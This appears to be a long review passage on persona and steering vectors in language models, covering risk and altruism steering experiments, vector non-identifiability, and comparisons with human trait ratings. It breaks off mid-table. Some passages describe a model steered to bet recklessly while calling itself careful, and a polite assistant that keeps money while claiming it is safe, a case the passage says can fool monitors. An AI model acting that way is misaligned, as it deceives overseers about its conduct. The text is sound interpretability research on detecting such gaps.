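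The best way to avoid this circularity is to test vectors on human-written text and compare the results with human ratings. Geng and colleagues did this with lines from Wikiquote, a collection of quotations, spoken by 256 fictional characters who hadn't appeared in their prompts. They measured Qwen2.5-7B's activations on these lines along 385 vectors and compared the results with volunteers' ratings of the same characters. The median correlation was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. This agreement is modest, but a quirk of the generator or the judge could hardly have produced it. Qwen may have recognised some famous lines and drawn on information about the characters from its training data.

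The failures came from characters whose speech gives a misleading impression of them. Little John's blunt lines registered as cold and self-interested, although volunteers rated him as a warm companion. Aladdin's clever talk registered as studious and disciplined, although volunteers saw him as spontaneous. The volunteers knew what these characters do in their stories as well as how they talk. A judge model or a person rating a single answer has only the words to go on.

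## Does the vector change what the model does, or only how it describes itself?

A high trait-expression score shows that a steered model writes like someone with the trait. If a model steered towards evil recommends keeping the neighbour's cash, the judge will rate the answer as evil, but the model has only given advice. Models now also send emails, make purchases and run code, so a developer needs to know whether a vector changes their choices as well as their words. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this for risk-taking by applying the same steering to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters while they answered questionnaires and while they gambled.

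### Two gambles and two questionnaires

Both gambles come from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards, knows how many of them are loss cards, and decides in advance how many to turn over. Each good card adds points, and a loss card ends the round with a large penalty. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money earned so far. Choosing more cards or more pumps means taking more risk.

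The models didn't write out their decisions. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probability that the model's next token would be each possible number, and computed

$$y = \log\frac{P(k > 16)}{P(k \le 16)},$$

where $k$ is the number of cards. If the chance of turning over more than half the deck rises from 20% to 50%, $y$ rises by about 1.4. The balloon version works the same way but is less reliable, because the models rarely began their answer with a bare number. It uses only about 4% of the probability.

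The first questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements, such as "is talkative", and none of them mentions risk. The researchers combined its five trait scores into one risk score, because people who take more risks tend to be more open and extraverted, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. The second, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky activities, such as not returning a wallet they found with $200 in it. A vector could change a model's answer to that item without changing how the model would act in that situation.

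Each test compares steering in the two opposite directions. The difference in $y$, or in the questionnaire score, is the swing $S$. Because any push changes the answers a little, the researchers also steered each model with eight random directions at the same strength. If the random swings have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the vector's effect is

$$z = \frac{S - m}{\sigma},$$

and it beats the control if $z$ is above 3.5. They averaged each result over 20 conditions, in which they varied the layers, the way they built the vector, and an unrelated role that the model was playing.

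### Vectors that change the talk and vectors that change the bets

The nine ways of building a vector draw on four sources. Two use instructions for the task, such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". Two use the model's own preferences instead of a written contrast. The researchers sorted versions of the game by how many cards or pumps the model preferred, then contrasted its activations on the high and low halves. Three use descriptions of a risk-taking person, and two use Big Five profiles that never mention risk.

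| Source of the vector | Gambling tests that beat the control | Median effect on gambling ($z$) | Median effect on questionnaires ($z$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles beat the control in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of 40 gambling tests. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that getting a model to call itself a risk-taker does not reliably make it take risks.

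By contrast, the vectors built from the model's own choices greatly changed its bets but hardly changed its questionnaire answers. They also kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the game they didn't come from. For instance, one vector built from balloon choices raised $y$ by 1.63 on balloons, which multiplies the odds of a bold choice by about five, but by only 0.03 on cards.

A general taste for risk should carry over from cards to balloons, so these vectors probably represent something narrower, perhaps how good the bet is. The versions of the card game differ in the number of loss cards and the size of the prizes, so a model may turn over many cards in one version simply because the odds are good. Subtracting the averages would then give a vector that makes the odds look better, and even a cautious player would respond to that. Choice-based vectors don't need a trait description,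 but someone still has to work out what they represent.

### How much of this is wording or strength?

Vectors built from task instructions seem to be the exception, because they changed both the bets and the questionnaire answers. But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible also contains a simpler message, to pick a big number. Kocielnik and colleagues built a vector from "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", which mention neither gains nor losses. This vector changed card choices by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the vector built from the instruction to take maximum risks.

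They then made twelve such vectors for surface features, including large quantities, task vocabulary, rating formats and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed those components from the steering vectors. If $\hat{q}_1, \dots, \hat{q}_{12}$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the surface features, the cleaned vector is

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{12} (v \cdot \hat{q}_i)\,\hat{q}_i.$$

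The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on gambling (95% interval 18% to 47%), while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. The remaining task-instruction effect did not exceed the control at any strength tested.

This may be too strict. Players take risks in this game by turning over many cards, so removing "pick a large number" could remove part of the intended behaviour along with the shortcut. Even so, the instruction vectors aren't evidence of a general disposition if most of their effect comes from a preference for big numbers.

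Weak steering doesn't explain why the descriptions failed. The researchers raised the strength to eight times the original for two of the three description methods and both profile methods, and the average effect on gambling stayed within the range of the random directions. A few individual results grew, but some in the wrong direction. At twice the original strength and above, two vectors meant to encourage risk made Qwen2.5-7B more cautious with cards.

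They also gave the models the same texts as system prompts, which had a median effect eleven times as large as steering. To compare the balance between conduct and self-description, they used the share

$$\frac{b}{|b| + |s|},$$

where $b$ is the change in gambling and $s$ the change in the questionnaires. A share of 0.5 means equal changes. The median was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for descriptions and profiles, so a written description does reach the bets when it is in the prompt, but it still changes the self-description far more.

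The two effects can be controlled separately. When the researchers combined a vector that changes a model's bets with one that changes its questionnaire answers, the bets and answers moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, the bets and answers showed opposite attitudes to risk in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Anyone with access to the activations could therefore make a model that bets recklessly describe itself as careful.

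### The persona-vector method in the same study

Only one of the nine methods was a persona vector in the sense of the 2025 pipeline, and it was the simplified version with fixed prompts, twelve shared questions and no judge filter. Eight of the 40 gambling tests used it, and it failed all eight. The researchers left it out of the higher-strength tests.

The vector raised every Big Five score, openness the most. This is odd for a risk-taker, who should score lower on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. A general tendency to agree with statements could explain it. The questionnaire includes reversed statements, such as "tends to be quiet" for extraversion, to roughly cancel out this tendency, but only 16 of the 44 statements are reversed, including just two of the ten for openness.

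Suppose steering raises agreement with every statement by the same amount $a$. The openness score then rises by $(8 - 2)a/10 = 0.6a$, extraversion and neuroticism by $0.25a$ each, and conscientiousness and agreeableness by about $0.11a$ each. Every score rises, with openness in front, as the researchers observed. The combined risk score also rises, by

$$0.6a + 0.25a - 0.11a - 0.11a - 0.25a = 0.38a,$$

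even though the model has only become more agreeable to questionnaires. This can't be the whole story for the description-based vectors as a group, which kept about two thirds of their effect after the removal of surface features, including agreement with the questionnaire's own items. It is still a reason not to read a higher score as proof that the model has come to see itself as bold.

The study didn't test the full pipeline, which might have done better. A generator asked about risk-taking would probably have written questions about bets and investments instead of parties and free afternoons, and the filter would have removed the answers in which the model declined to play the part. Both changes should bring the vector closer to the gambling tasks. But another of the nine methods used descriptions of someone who "happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards", and its vectors didn't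 change the bets either. The study also covers only one trait and single decisions.

### Steering in games with money

The best evidence that persona vectors can change choices comes from Sun and Zhang, who steered Qwen2.5-7B with an altruism vector in six games. Their method for making the vector was closer to the original, with questions written for the trait and a judge to filter the answers. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give to another player who has no say, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a coefficient of 3. With steering, it also offered more in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split, and cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

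The explanations changed too. In the Dictator Game, "kind" appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering and 1.1 times at a coefficient of 3, while "utility" almost disappeared.

Two differences might explain why the altruism vector changed the model's decisions when the risk-taking vector didn't. First, the material used to build the altruism vector was very similar to the test. The generator wrote dilemmas about charity, volunteering and helping colleagues, and the positive prompts told the model to recommend sacrifices of time and money, which is nearly the same as giving away part of $100. Second, the model in the altruism test wrote out its decision with a reason, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues measured the first token of the answer, before any reasoning could affect it. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A direct test would run one vector through both kinds of measurement.

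Some of the increase may also be a side effect of disrupting the model. When Sun and Zhang steered strongly away from altruism, with coefficients below −2, the model offered more money in the Dictator and Ultimatum games instead of less. Disruption alone is unlikely to produce all the talk of kindness, but they did not try steering in random directions, which would show how much of the extra $40 comes from disruption.

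A second vector, made with the same method, gives a clearer reason for caution. Its description of forgiveness includes giving second chances and being willing to restore trust after someone has broken it. Steering towards it raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game, but made the model's choices less forgiving in several of them. In the Trust Game, the model can send money to a partner who previously kept everything, and whatever it sends triples in value. With strong steering, the model talked about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and see the potential gain from investing.

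The judge had rated the language of reconciliation. Altruism showed a smaller gap of the same kind in a game where the model owes someone an apology. Between steering coefficients of 0 and 5, the model's altruism rating tripled, while the compensation it offered rose by half. So steering can change what the model does, but a rising score doesn't show how much its conduct changes, or even in which direction.

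### Changing one trait without the others

A vector that changes one behaviour should leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. Feng and colleagues tested this by using their Big Five vectors to intervene on several traits at once, and concluded that the traits can vary independently. This is consistent with their vector arithmetic results, in which adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

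The independence is limited, since Feng and colleagues' vectors for nervous and careless point in partly the same direction. They knew that models often behave differently from how they describe themselves, so they turned the questionnaire statements into scenarios and had a judge model rate the responses. This is better than asking a model to rate itself, but a model's answer to a scenario about a party is still a written account of what it would do, which is a larger problem for using the work as evidence about conduct. The result shows that the vectors can separate traits in text, but not whether an outgoing vector would make an agent contact more people.

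### Many vectors with the same effect

Even when a vector changes the right behaviour, the model may not use that direction to represent the trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that infinitely many vectors fit the same observations. Steering vectors would then be non-identifiable, meaning that behaviour can never single out one vector.

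Their argument starts with the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, written $o(h)$ for a residual stream $h$. For a small push,

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each token's score responds to each number in the residual stream. Suppose there is a direction $v_0$ to which the scores don't respond at all, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

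$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

and steering with $v + v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. Adding twice $v_0$, or a hundred times, makes no difference either.

In the example with two numbers, suppose the later layers ignore the second number. Steering with (4, 0) or (4, 3) would then have the same effect. But the two vectors would give different readings when used for monitoring, because an answer at (1, 8) has a projection of 1 on the first and 5.6 on the second. A successful steering test therefore doesn't show that a vector works for monitoring.

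The algebra is sound for small pushes, but it assumes that some direction has no effect on the output. $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on the wallet question might affect an answer about a friend's secret. Two vectors are interchangeable only if they have the same effect on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that Llama-3.1-8B uses only about 59 of the 4,096 dimensions at its middle layer, based on how its activations vary over 200 prompts. They did not measure how its outputs respond to a push. If they recorded one activation per prompt, they could not have found more than 200 dimensions, however many the model uses.

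The experiments used vectors for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular direction of length 1 changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. However, the added direction had length 1 even when the steering vector was long, so in some cases it may have been too small to matter.

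In another test, the researchers made the added direction as long as the vector itself and measured how far the next-token scores moved. In Qwen, the scores moved about as far as steering had originally moved them (40.9 against 43.7 for formality). The researchers point out that replacing the whole vector with a random one moved the scores further still, so the added direction caused only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much change. But a random vector of the same length is almost perpendicular to the original, so it is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from the original as the perturbed vector is. If the added direction were nothing special, one would therefore expect a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$. The ratios for Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so the case is somewhat stronger there.

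They also compared vectors made by subtracting averages with vectors made by principal component analysis. The cosines between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This result is harder to explain away, although two vectors that both had little effect would also produce similar scores.

The weaker conclusion, that quite different vectors can have similar effects, is well supported elsewhere. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three evil vectors all worked, though their cosines with one another were below 0.5. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a search that found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that make a model write code. They also found that most of their own vectors changed direction so much that versions eight layers apart were almost unrelated. The persona vector was the most stable, with a cosine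 of 0.4 to 0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers.

Steering a model into malice shows that a researcher has found an evil vector, but calling it *the* evil vector takes more evidence. The recipe does give a definite vector for a given set of prompts, questions and filtered answers, because it subtracts one average activation from another. Steering can't establish which part of that difference causes the malice, or whether the model uses the same part when it is malicious without steering.

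### One vector with several effects

The name "evil vector" can also mislead because more of the vector need not mean more evil, as Hewitt (2026) shows in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that directions in a model's activations correspond to concepts. Hewitt examines two assumptions that usually come with it: that a longer vector means a stronger concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

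He trained a single vector $v$ to steer for four different tasks at four different strengths, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$. One of the tasks was to make the response negative in tone. The vectors $\alpha_1 v, \dots, \alpha_4 v$ all lie along the same line, but each steers for only one of the tasks. He also trained two vectors that steer for their own tasks when used separately, but for an unrelated third task when added together.

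One objection is that Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave this way, while persona vectors come from ordinary answers. He replies that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who considers averages more natural should define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. His reply is a fair challenge to the hypothesis as a general law, but his experiments show only that such vectors exist, not that the persona pipeline tends to produce them.

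For persona vectors, the evidence is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that most trait scores rose almost linearly as the coefficient increased from −1 to 2, with correlations above 0.9, and that adding vectors together worked as expected. Outside a tested range, steering can have unexpected effects. For example, strong steering away from altruism made the model more generous. A persona vector's name is therefore a reliable guide to its effect only at the strengths and in the combinations that someone has tested. Adding an evil vector to a humour vector might make the model's jokes cruel, but this would need to be tested.

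Two further results count against a simple match between vectors and concepts. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to examine steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model. The feature for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 components at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoders could be causing this mismatch, since they are imperfect and may lack a clean feature for many concepts. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) starts from the fact that the same vector can work on one input and fail on the next, which would be surprising if a concept had a single direction for all inputs.

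### Reading the voice instead of the character

Monitoring faces a similar problem, because what a speaker says may not match what they do. In Geng and colleagues' test on fictional characters' lines, the results matched volunteers' ratings more closely on the 195 traits for which the model's associations were most like people's. On those traits, the median correlation was 0.40 and Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* reached 0.77, but the correlation was negative for about 7% of characters.

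Geng and colleagues attribute all these failures to the vectors picking up a "speech persona", the self that a character's words present. Besides Little John and Aladdin, they mention Denny Crane, a lawyer in decline. He speaks confidently, so the projections show someone focused and precise, but the volunteers rated him absent-minded. The researchers also note that they compared patterns of similarity and didn't test whether the model uses these directions when it writes.

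A monitor for evil could have the same weakness. It might score a blunt assistant that returns every wallet as worse than a polite one that keeps the cash. If the polite one also tells the neighbour that the money is safe, its words alone may give the monitor little to detect, and a developer would have to check where the money went.

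## Which human choices remain in an automated pipeline?

A person still has to choose a trait and define it, but the definition can be short. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, made vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair they supplied a sentence or two, which two language models used to write 2,000 stories. The whole set of more than two million stories cost about $500.

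They call this guidance the only human input per pair. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", it describes one agent who works towards the intended goal and another who exploits the reward system for credit without achieving it. That is a fair count per pair, but they also made decisions that apply to all the pairs. They picked the 1,036 pairs, the five languages and the ten genres, had the models give both stories in a pair the same setup, put the same two worked examples in every request, and skipped the first 50 tokens of each story when averaging. Choices like these take less work per vector as the number of vectors grows, but they still affect every vector.

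### Decision by decision

The table follows the usual pipeline from the trait to the name of the finished vector. "Model, from human text" means that a model works out the answer from a description that a person wrote.

| Decision | Who usually decides | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Person, sometimes with a model's suggestions | Lu and colleagues drew up their roles with Claude |
| Definition | Person, sometimes from a model's draft | Scherbakov and colleagues drafted their guidance with models and settled the final wording themselves |
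| Opposite | Person, or model from human text | Feng and colleagues described both poles, while Claude Haiku chose detachment as the opposite of empathy |
| Prompts, questions and rubric | Model, from human text | The generator expands the description |
| Answers | Model | The target model acts out the trait as it understands it |
| Which answers to keep | Model, with a person's cutoff | The judge gives a score, and researchers decide that 50 or 70 is enough |
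| Layer and strength | Person, with the help of test scores | Sun and Zhang focused on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B |
| Name of the vector | Person | The researcher reuses the word from the description |

The choice of opposite can matter as much as the choice of trait. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for honesty, and the residual stream has only two dimensions, one that rises with truthfulness and one that rises with bluntness. Honest answers average (6, 4). Deceptive answers that are just as blunt average (1, 4), and subtracting this from the honest average gives the vector (5, 0). Tactful answers, which are nearly as truthful but much gentler, average (5, 0), and subtracting this from the honest average gives (1, 4). A researcher could call either result the honesty vector, but their cosine similarity is only 0.24, and steering with the second vector would mostly make a model blunter.

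Scherbakov and colleagues define a direction by a pair of concepts rather than a single one. They criticise the method of Sofroniew and colleagues, who compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Most emotions on such a list are unpleasant, so a vector for calm will mainly point towards pleasant feeling in general rather than away from anxiety. The vector's meaning also changes whenever someone adds words to the list or removes them.

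People also choose how many examples to use, and a vector can seem to work long before its direction is stable. Scherbakov and colleagues tested how well their vectors separate new stories about a concept from stories about its opposite. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random story about the concept scores higher than a random story about the opposite, so guessing gives 0.5. With eight stories per pole, the median AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per pole, the cosine similarity was above 0.99. Geng and colleagues set a minimum of ten strong answers per pole. Short answers to shared scenarios may vary less than stories in five languages, but the traits that barely met this minimum probably have less stable directions than the rest.

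Researchers choose the layer partly by whether the results make sense to them. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 because its effects were stable and interpretable, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues fixed their layers in advance based on earlier findings. Choosing a layer because its effects are interpretable favours directions that fit ideas people already have.

The last human choice is what to name the vector, and it often gets the least attention. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax and framing as well as in the intended concept, so the vector may encode those differences instead. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors made by subtracting averages steered models towards a broad mixture of topics, which a single trait word hides.

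Some clusters and directions have no trait description to take a name from, so a person or a model has to name them. Scherbakov and colleagues sorted their vectors into 30 clusters by computer and named the clusters by hand. Lu and colleagues named the main directions of variation among their roles based on the roles at each end. They put question marks after some of the names, such as "solitary ↔ relational?". Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude name their clusters of emotions.

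### Three senses of authorship

Authorship can mean writing the examples, making the choices or supplying the concept. Automation has affected each of these differently.

People now rarely write the examples themselves. They step in when models fail or refuse to write them, as when Moskvoretskii and colleagues edited evil stories by hand. The choice of model still affects the vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors made from one generator's stories separated the other generator's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, but the vectors' directions were less similar across generators than across languages or genres. Both generators had worked from the same guidance, so the difference came from what each added.

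People still make most of the choices, but models have begun to make some. Some of the rating scales that Geng and colleagues started with described things other than personality, such as age, build and occupation. The researchers chose which categories to exclude, and GPT-4.1-mini decided which scales belonged to them.

The source of the concept is harder to identify, because the researcher supplies only part of it. A researcher provides the word "evil" and a sentence about it, without specifying whether an evil person gloats, or would rob a poor neighbour as readily as a rich one. The generator and the target model fill in such details from what they learned in training, mostly from text that people wrote. Evidence that a model added something the researcher didn't write is therefore not evidence that it added something no person had written.

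### Where the lists of traits come from

A study of many traits needs a list, and the list determines what the study can find.

| List | Entries | Who compiled it |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five poles, used by Feng and colleagues | 10 | Psychologists |
| Zeng and colleagues | 53 traits | Researchers, from the literature on therapy, personality, education and AI agents |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 emotion words | Researchers |
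| Lu and colleagues | 275 roles | Researchers, in several rounds with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Geng and colleagues | 499 scales, cut to 385 | Contributors to an online personality quiz |
| Scherbakov and colleagues | 1,036 pairs | Researchers, with help from models on the wording |

The Big Five began as a list of words. In 1936, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled about 18,000 English terms for describing people, and over the next half century others used statistics to reduce such lists to five broad dimensions. Scherbakov and colleagues include the Big Five among their 148 classes of concept, along with moral foundations and basic human values from psychology. They also include classes about AI, such as sleeper agents (models with hidden harmful behaviour) and the personas people use to get around a model's safety training.

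Claude's help may have widened the list of roles, which includes gamer, oracle and hive, but people still invented these characters. Researchers also reuse one another's traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues took evil and sycophancy from the original persona-vector work and added impoliteness and humour, and Zeng and colleagues also included all four. As a result, much of what researchers know about persona vectors concerns the same few traits.

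Zeng and colleagues are unusually explicit about how they chose traits. They wanted traits that the literature supports and that readers can tell apart, and they wanted each setting to include both desirable and undesirable behaviour. The agentic list hardly meets the last criterion. It consists of resourceful, opportunistic, context-aware, adaptable, collaborative, autonomous, goal-oriented, curious and ethical, and only "opportunistic" sounds like a fault. Both models showed all nine traits by default, but the result might have differed if the list had included "reckless" or "secretive".

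### 385 vectors and 73,920 relations

If a model contributes something of its own, that contribution should show up in what the researchers didn't specify. Geng and colleagues specified 385 traits but not how they were related, then compared the relations among the vectors with the relations in human ratings.

The ratings come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers gave 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. For each trait, the researchers listed the average ratings of 2,000 characters. If the characters who score high on one trait also tend to score high on another, the two lists have a high correlation. On the model's side, each trait has a vector of 3,584 numbers from Qwen2.5-7B, and the correlation between two vectors shows how nearly they point the same way. Every pair of traits therefore has a human figure and a model figure, as in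 this invented example:

| Pair of traits | Human ratings | Model vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and forgiving | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Kind and diligent | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Diligent and reckless | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The model's figures are all closer to zero, but they rise and fall with the human ones, so the correlation between the two columns is 0.99. If $H_{ij}$ is the human figure for traits $i$ and $j$, and $M_{ij}$ the model's figure, the measure is

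$$r = \mathrm{corr}\bigl(\{H_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{M_{ij}\}_{i<j}\bigr).$$

The 385 traits form 73,920 pairs, and the correlation across all of them was 0.765. Each trait appears in 384 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and an ordinary significance test would be misleading. Geng and colleagues instead shuffled the model's traits 10,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. The shuffled correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.0037, and none came close to 0.765.

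Synonyms could produce some of this match without any wider understanding of personality. The researchers therefore grouped traits that people treat as nearly interchangeable and dropped all pairs within a group. They linked any two traits whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. The match was still 0.708 across the remaining 58,623 pairs.

Principal component analysis found two main directions of variation among the vectors. One accounted for 37% of the variation and separated knowledgeable, precise and diligent from ignorant, vague and lazy. The other accounted for 22% and separated warm, kind and forgiving from cold, cruel and vengeful. Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2020) describe much the same two dimensions in human impressions: warmth (what other people intend) and competence (whether they can carry it out). Removing the competence direction from every vector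 left a correlation of 0.61, so the match doesn't depend on that direction alone.

In Geng and colleagues' main result, the characters named in the prompts came from the same ratings and can make related vectors more alike, so their statement that they supplied no information about how traits relate isn't quite right for that result. The prompts used five characters at each end of 385 scales. Those 3,850 places were filled by 877 characters, so each was used more than four times on average.

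Prompts that gave only the trait word avoid this overlap, so their lower match of 0.635 is the fairer test. This figure is slightly favourable because, like the others, it comes from layer 20, which gave the best match of the layers tested. It is still far above chance, and no one on the team had written down the relations it measures.

### Vectors before anyone trains a persona

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether developers put these traits into a model when they gave it the character of a helpful assistant. They ran the pipeline on 17 saved versions of OLMo-3 from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model only learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that stage, well before the developers began to train an assistant.

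The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still had only a small effect at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that evil is simple and common online, whereas humour takes skills that the model was still learning. The pipeline can't detect traits in versions of the model too early to give coherent answers, so the traits may have formed sooner.

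The earliest vectors were rough, with a cosine of only about 0.3 to their counterparts at the end of pretraining, but they still steered the finished, instruction-trained model towards the same traits. Results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, which was trained on different data. Lu and colleagues also found that the main directions among roles were nearly the same in a base model and its instruction-trained version. However, the base model was given answers that the instruction-trained version had written, which may have made the two look more alike.

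The early vectors are good evidence that later training doesn't create these directions and that the pipeline draws on distinctions the model has already learned. But they don't show that the model naturally divides up character this way. The researchers used the same four trait descriptions and the same judge at every checkpoint, so they measured when the model became able to act out those descriptions and would have missed any other trait that had formed by then. Even 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining is more than ten billion tokens, which is enough text for the model to learn from human writing how villains talk.

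### Human impressions, learned from human text

Geng and colleagues make clear that they compared the model with people's shared impressions, which aren't a direct measure of personality either. In *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) distinguish several reasons why ratings of two traits might correlate. The traits may have a common cause, or one may lead to the other. But the words may also overlap in meaning, some raters may agree with almost any statement, and people may rate someone they like as more joyful and less jealous. Averaging over many raters removes individual habits, but not their shared dislike of a villain.

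Psychologists have argued for decades about whether trait ratings reflect people's behaviour or the meanings of trait words. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, describe seven studies reviewed by Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade. When observers rated people from memory, the relations between traits correlated at about 0.75 with similarities in the words' meanings, but at only about 0.25 with the relations in behaviour recorded on the spot. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that people use language to fill in what they haven't seen.

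Romer and Revelle blamed the way the observers had recorded behaviour. The observers put each act under a single heading, so a friendly remark might count as warm but not as extraverted, which hid real connections between the two. When observers in Romer and Revelle's own experiment scored each act under every heading, the meaning of the words affected the records made on the spot, and this effect fully explained the relation between the words' meaning and the later ratings. Both sides therefore accept that language shapes trait ratings, but they disagree about whether it distorts them.

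Fictional characters have no behaviour to check beyond what an author wrote. An author who makes a villain cruel will often make him vengeful as well, because readers expect it. The ratings reflect such expectations, and a language model learns from text that contains them. People also supplied the rating scales and, in the main experiment, the characters' names. One would expect a high correlation if the model had simply learned how people write about one another.

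Models can also infer many of these relations from wording alone. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales* describes a model that uses the text of survey questions to predict how their answers will correlate. Cutler and Condon (2023), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, recovered much of the structure of personality from how language models handle trait adjectives, although they recovered neuroticism and openness only weakly and inconsistently.

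The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues gave a similar result. Their main directions correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81) and intensity (0.66) for the 45 emotions that had such ratings. The researchers don't find this surprising, and suspect that a simple analysis of the emotion words might show the same thing. The same may be true of the personality traits, because dropping near-synonyms removes the closest overlaps in meaning but leaves many looser ones. Comparing the results with the similarity of the trait words alone would show how much the vectors add.

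The model's knowledge of how traits relate came from people, so the model hasn't discovered how personality works. But it can still supply knowledge that the person using it lacks, so the researchers didn't necessarily write everything the vectors contain. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), every AI model tested beat most laypeople and most academic experts at predicting these correlations.

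### A vector for Coke and Pepsi

The quiz also included scales that few psychologists would call traits, such as Coke–Pepsi, plastic–wooden, Greek–Roman and melee–ranged. The pipeline returned a vector for each, because the scenarios passed the screening and GPT-4.1-mini confidently scored enough answers at each end of the scale.

The pipeline had worked correctly. The difference between two averages is zero only if they are identical, and any two collections of text differ in some way. One group of five characters gave the Coke answers and another group gave the Pepsi answers, so the vector contains whatever distinguishes the two groups.

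The comparison with human ratings does flag most of these scales. For each trait, Geng and colleagues took the model's 384 figures for how that trait relates to the others and correlated them with the human figures. The median correlation was 0.80. The highest was 0.92, for empath–psychopath, while plastic–wooden had a correlation of 0.23 and Coke–Pepsi 0.10. The researchers conclude that the model and the human ratings disagree only on traits for which the human ratings contain little reliable information.

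That is too simple, because insider–outsider (0.01) and activist–nonpartisan (−0.14) also scored badly, and both describe recognisable differences between people. Activist–nonpartisan may have scored badly because its opposite was poorly chosen, since an activist can be nonpartisan and a party member can be passive. A high score is also limited evidence, because it shows that the model and the raters connect a trait with the same other traits, which would also happen if they shared a stereotype.

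*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks give plausible results even when the network's weights are random. In one demonstration, a simple classifier could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from a language model that had never been trained. The title refers to a famous warning from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used a standard analysis that seemed to find brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper recommends testing each method on a system known to lack whatever the method is meant to find.

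The usual controls are not enough to show that a persona vector is named correctly. A Coke–Pepsi vector could pass even the shuffled-label test that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used. If the two groups of characters talk differently, only the correct labels will capture the difference. Passing would show that the two sets of answers differ, but not that "Coke" and "Pepsi" are sensible names for the difference.

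Questionnaires can have the same weakness, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy gave GPT-4 an oven manual, and it wrote items that looked like a personality test. They also had it write questions from an astrology textbook and gave these to 600 people. The answers formed broader patterns that resembled established personality dimensions, rather than the groups that astrology predicts. The problem with the astrological categories became visible only when people answered the questions.

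## Can a direction be found before anyone names the trait?

The Coke–Pepsi vector exists only because someone put those two words on a list. The usual pipeline returns a direction for any trait people describe, but only for those traits. In other methods, people supply the concept later or in another form.

| Method | What people supply before the search | Where the name comes from |
|---|---|---|
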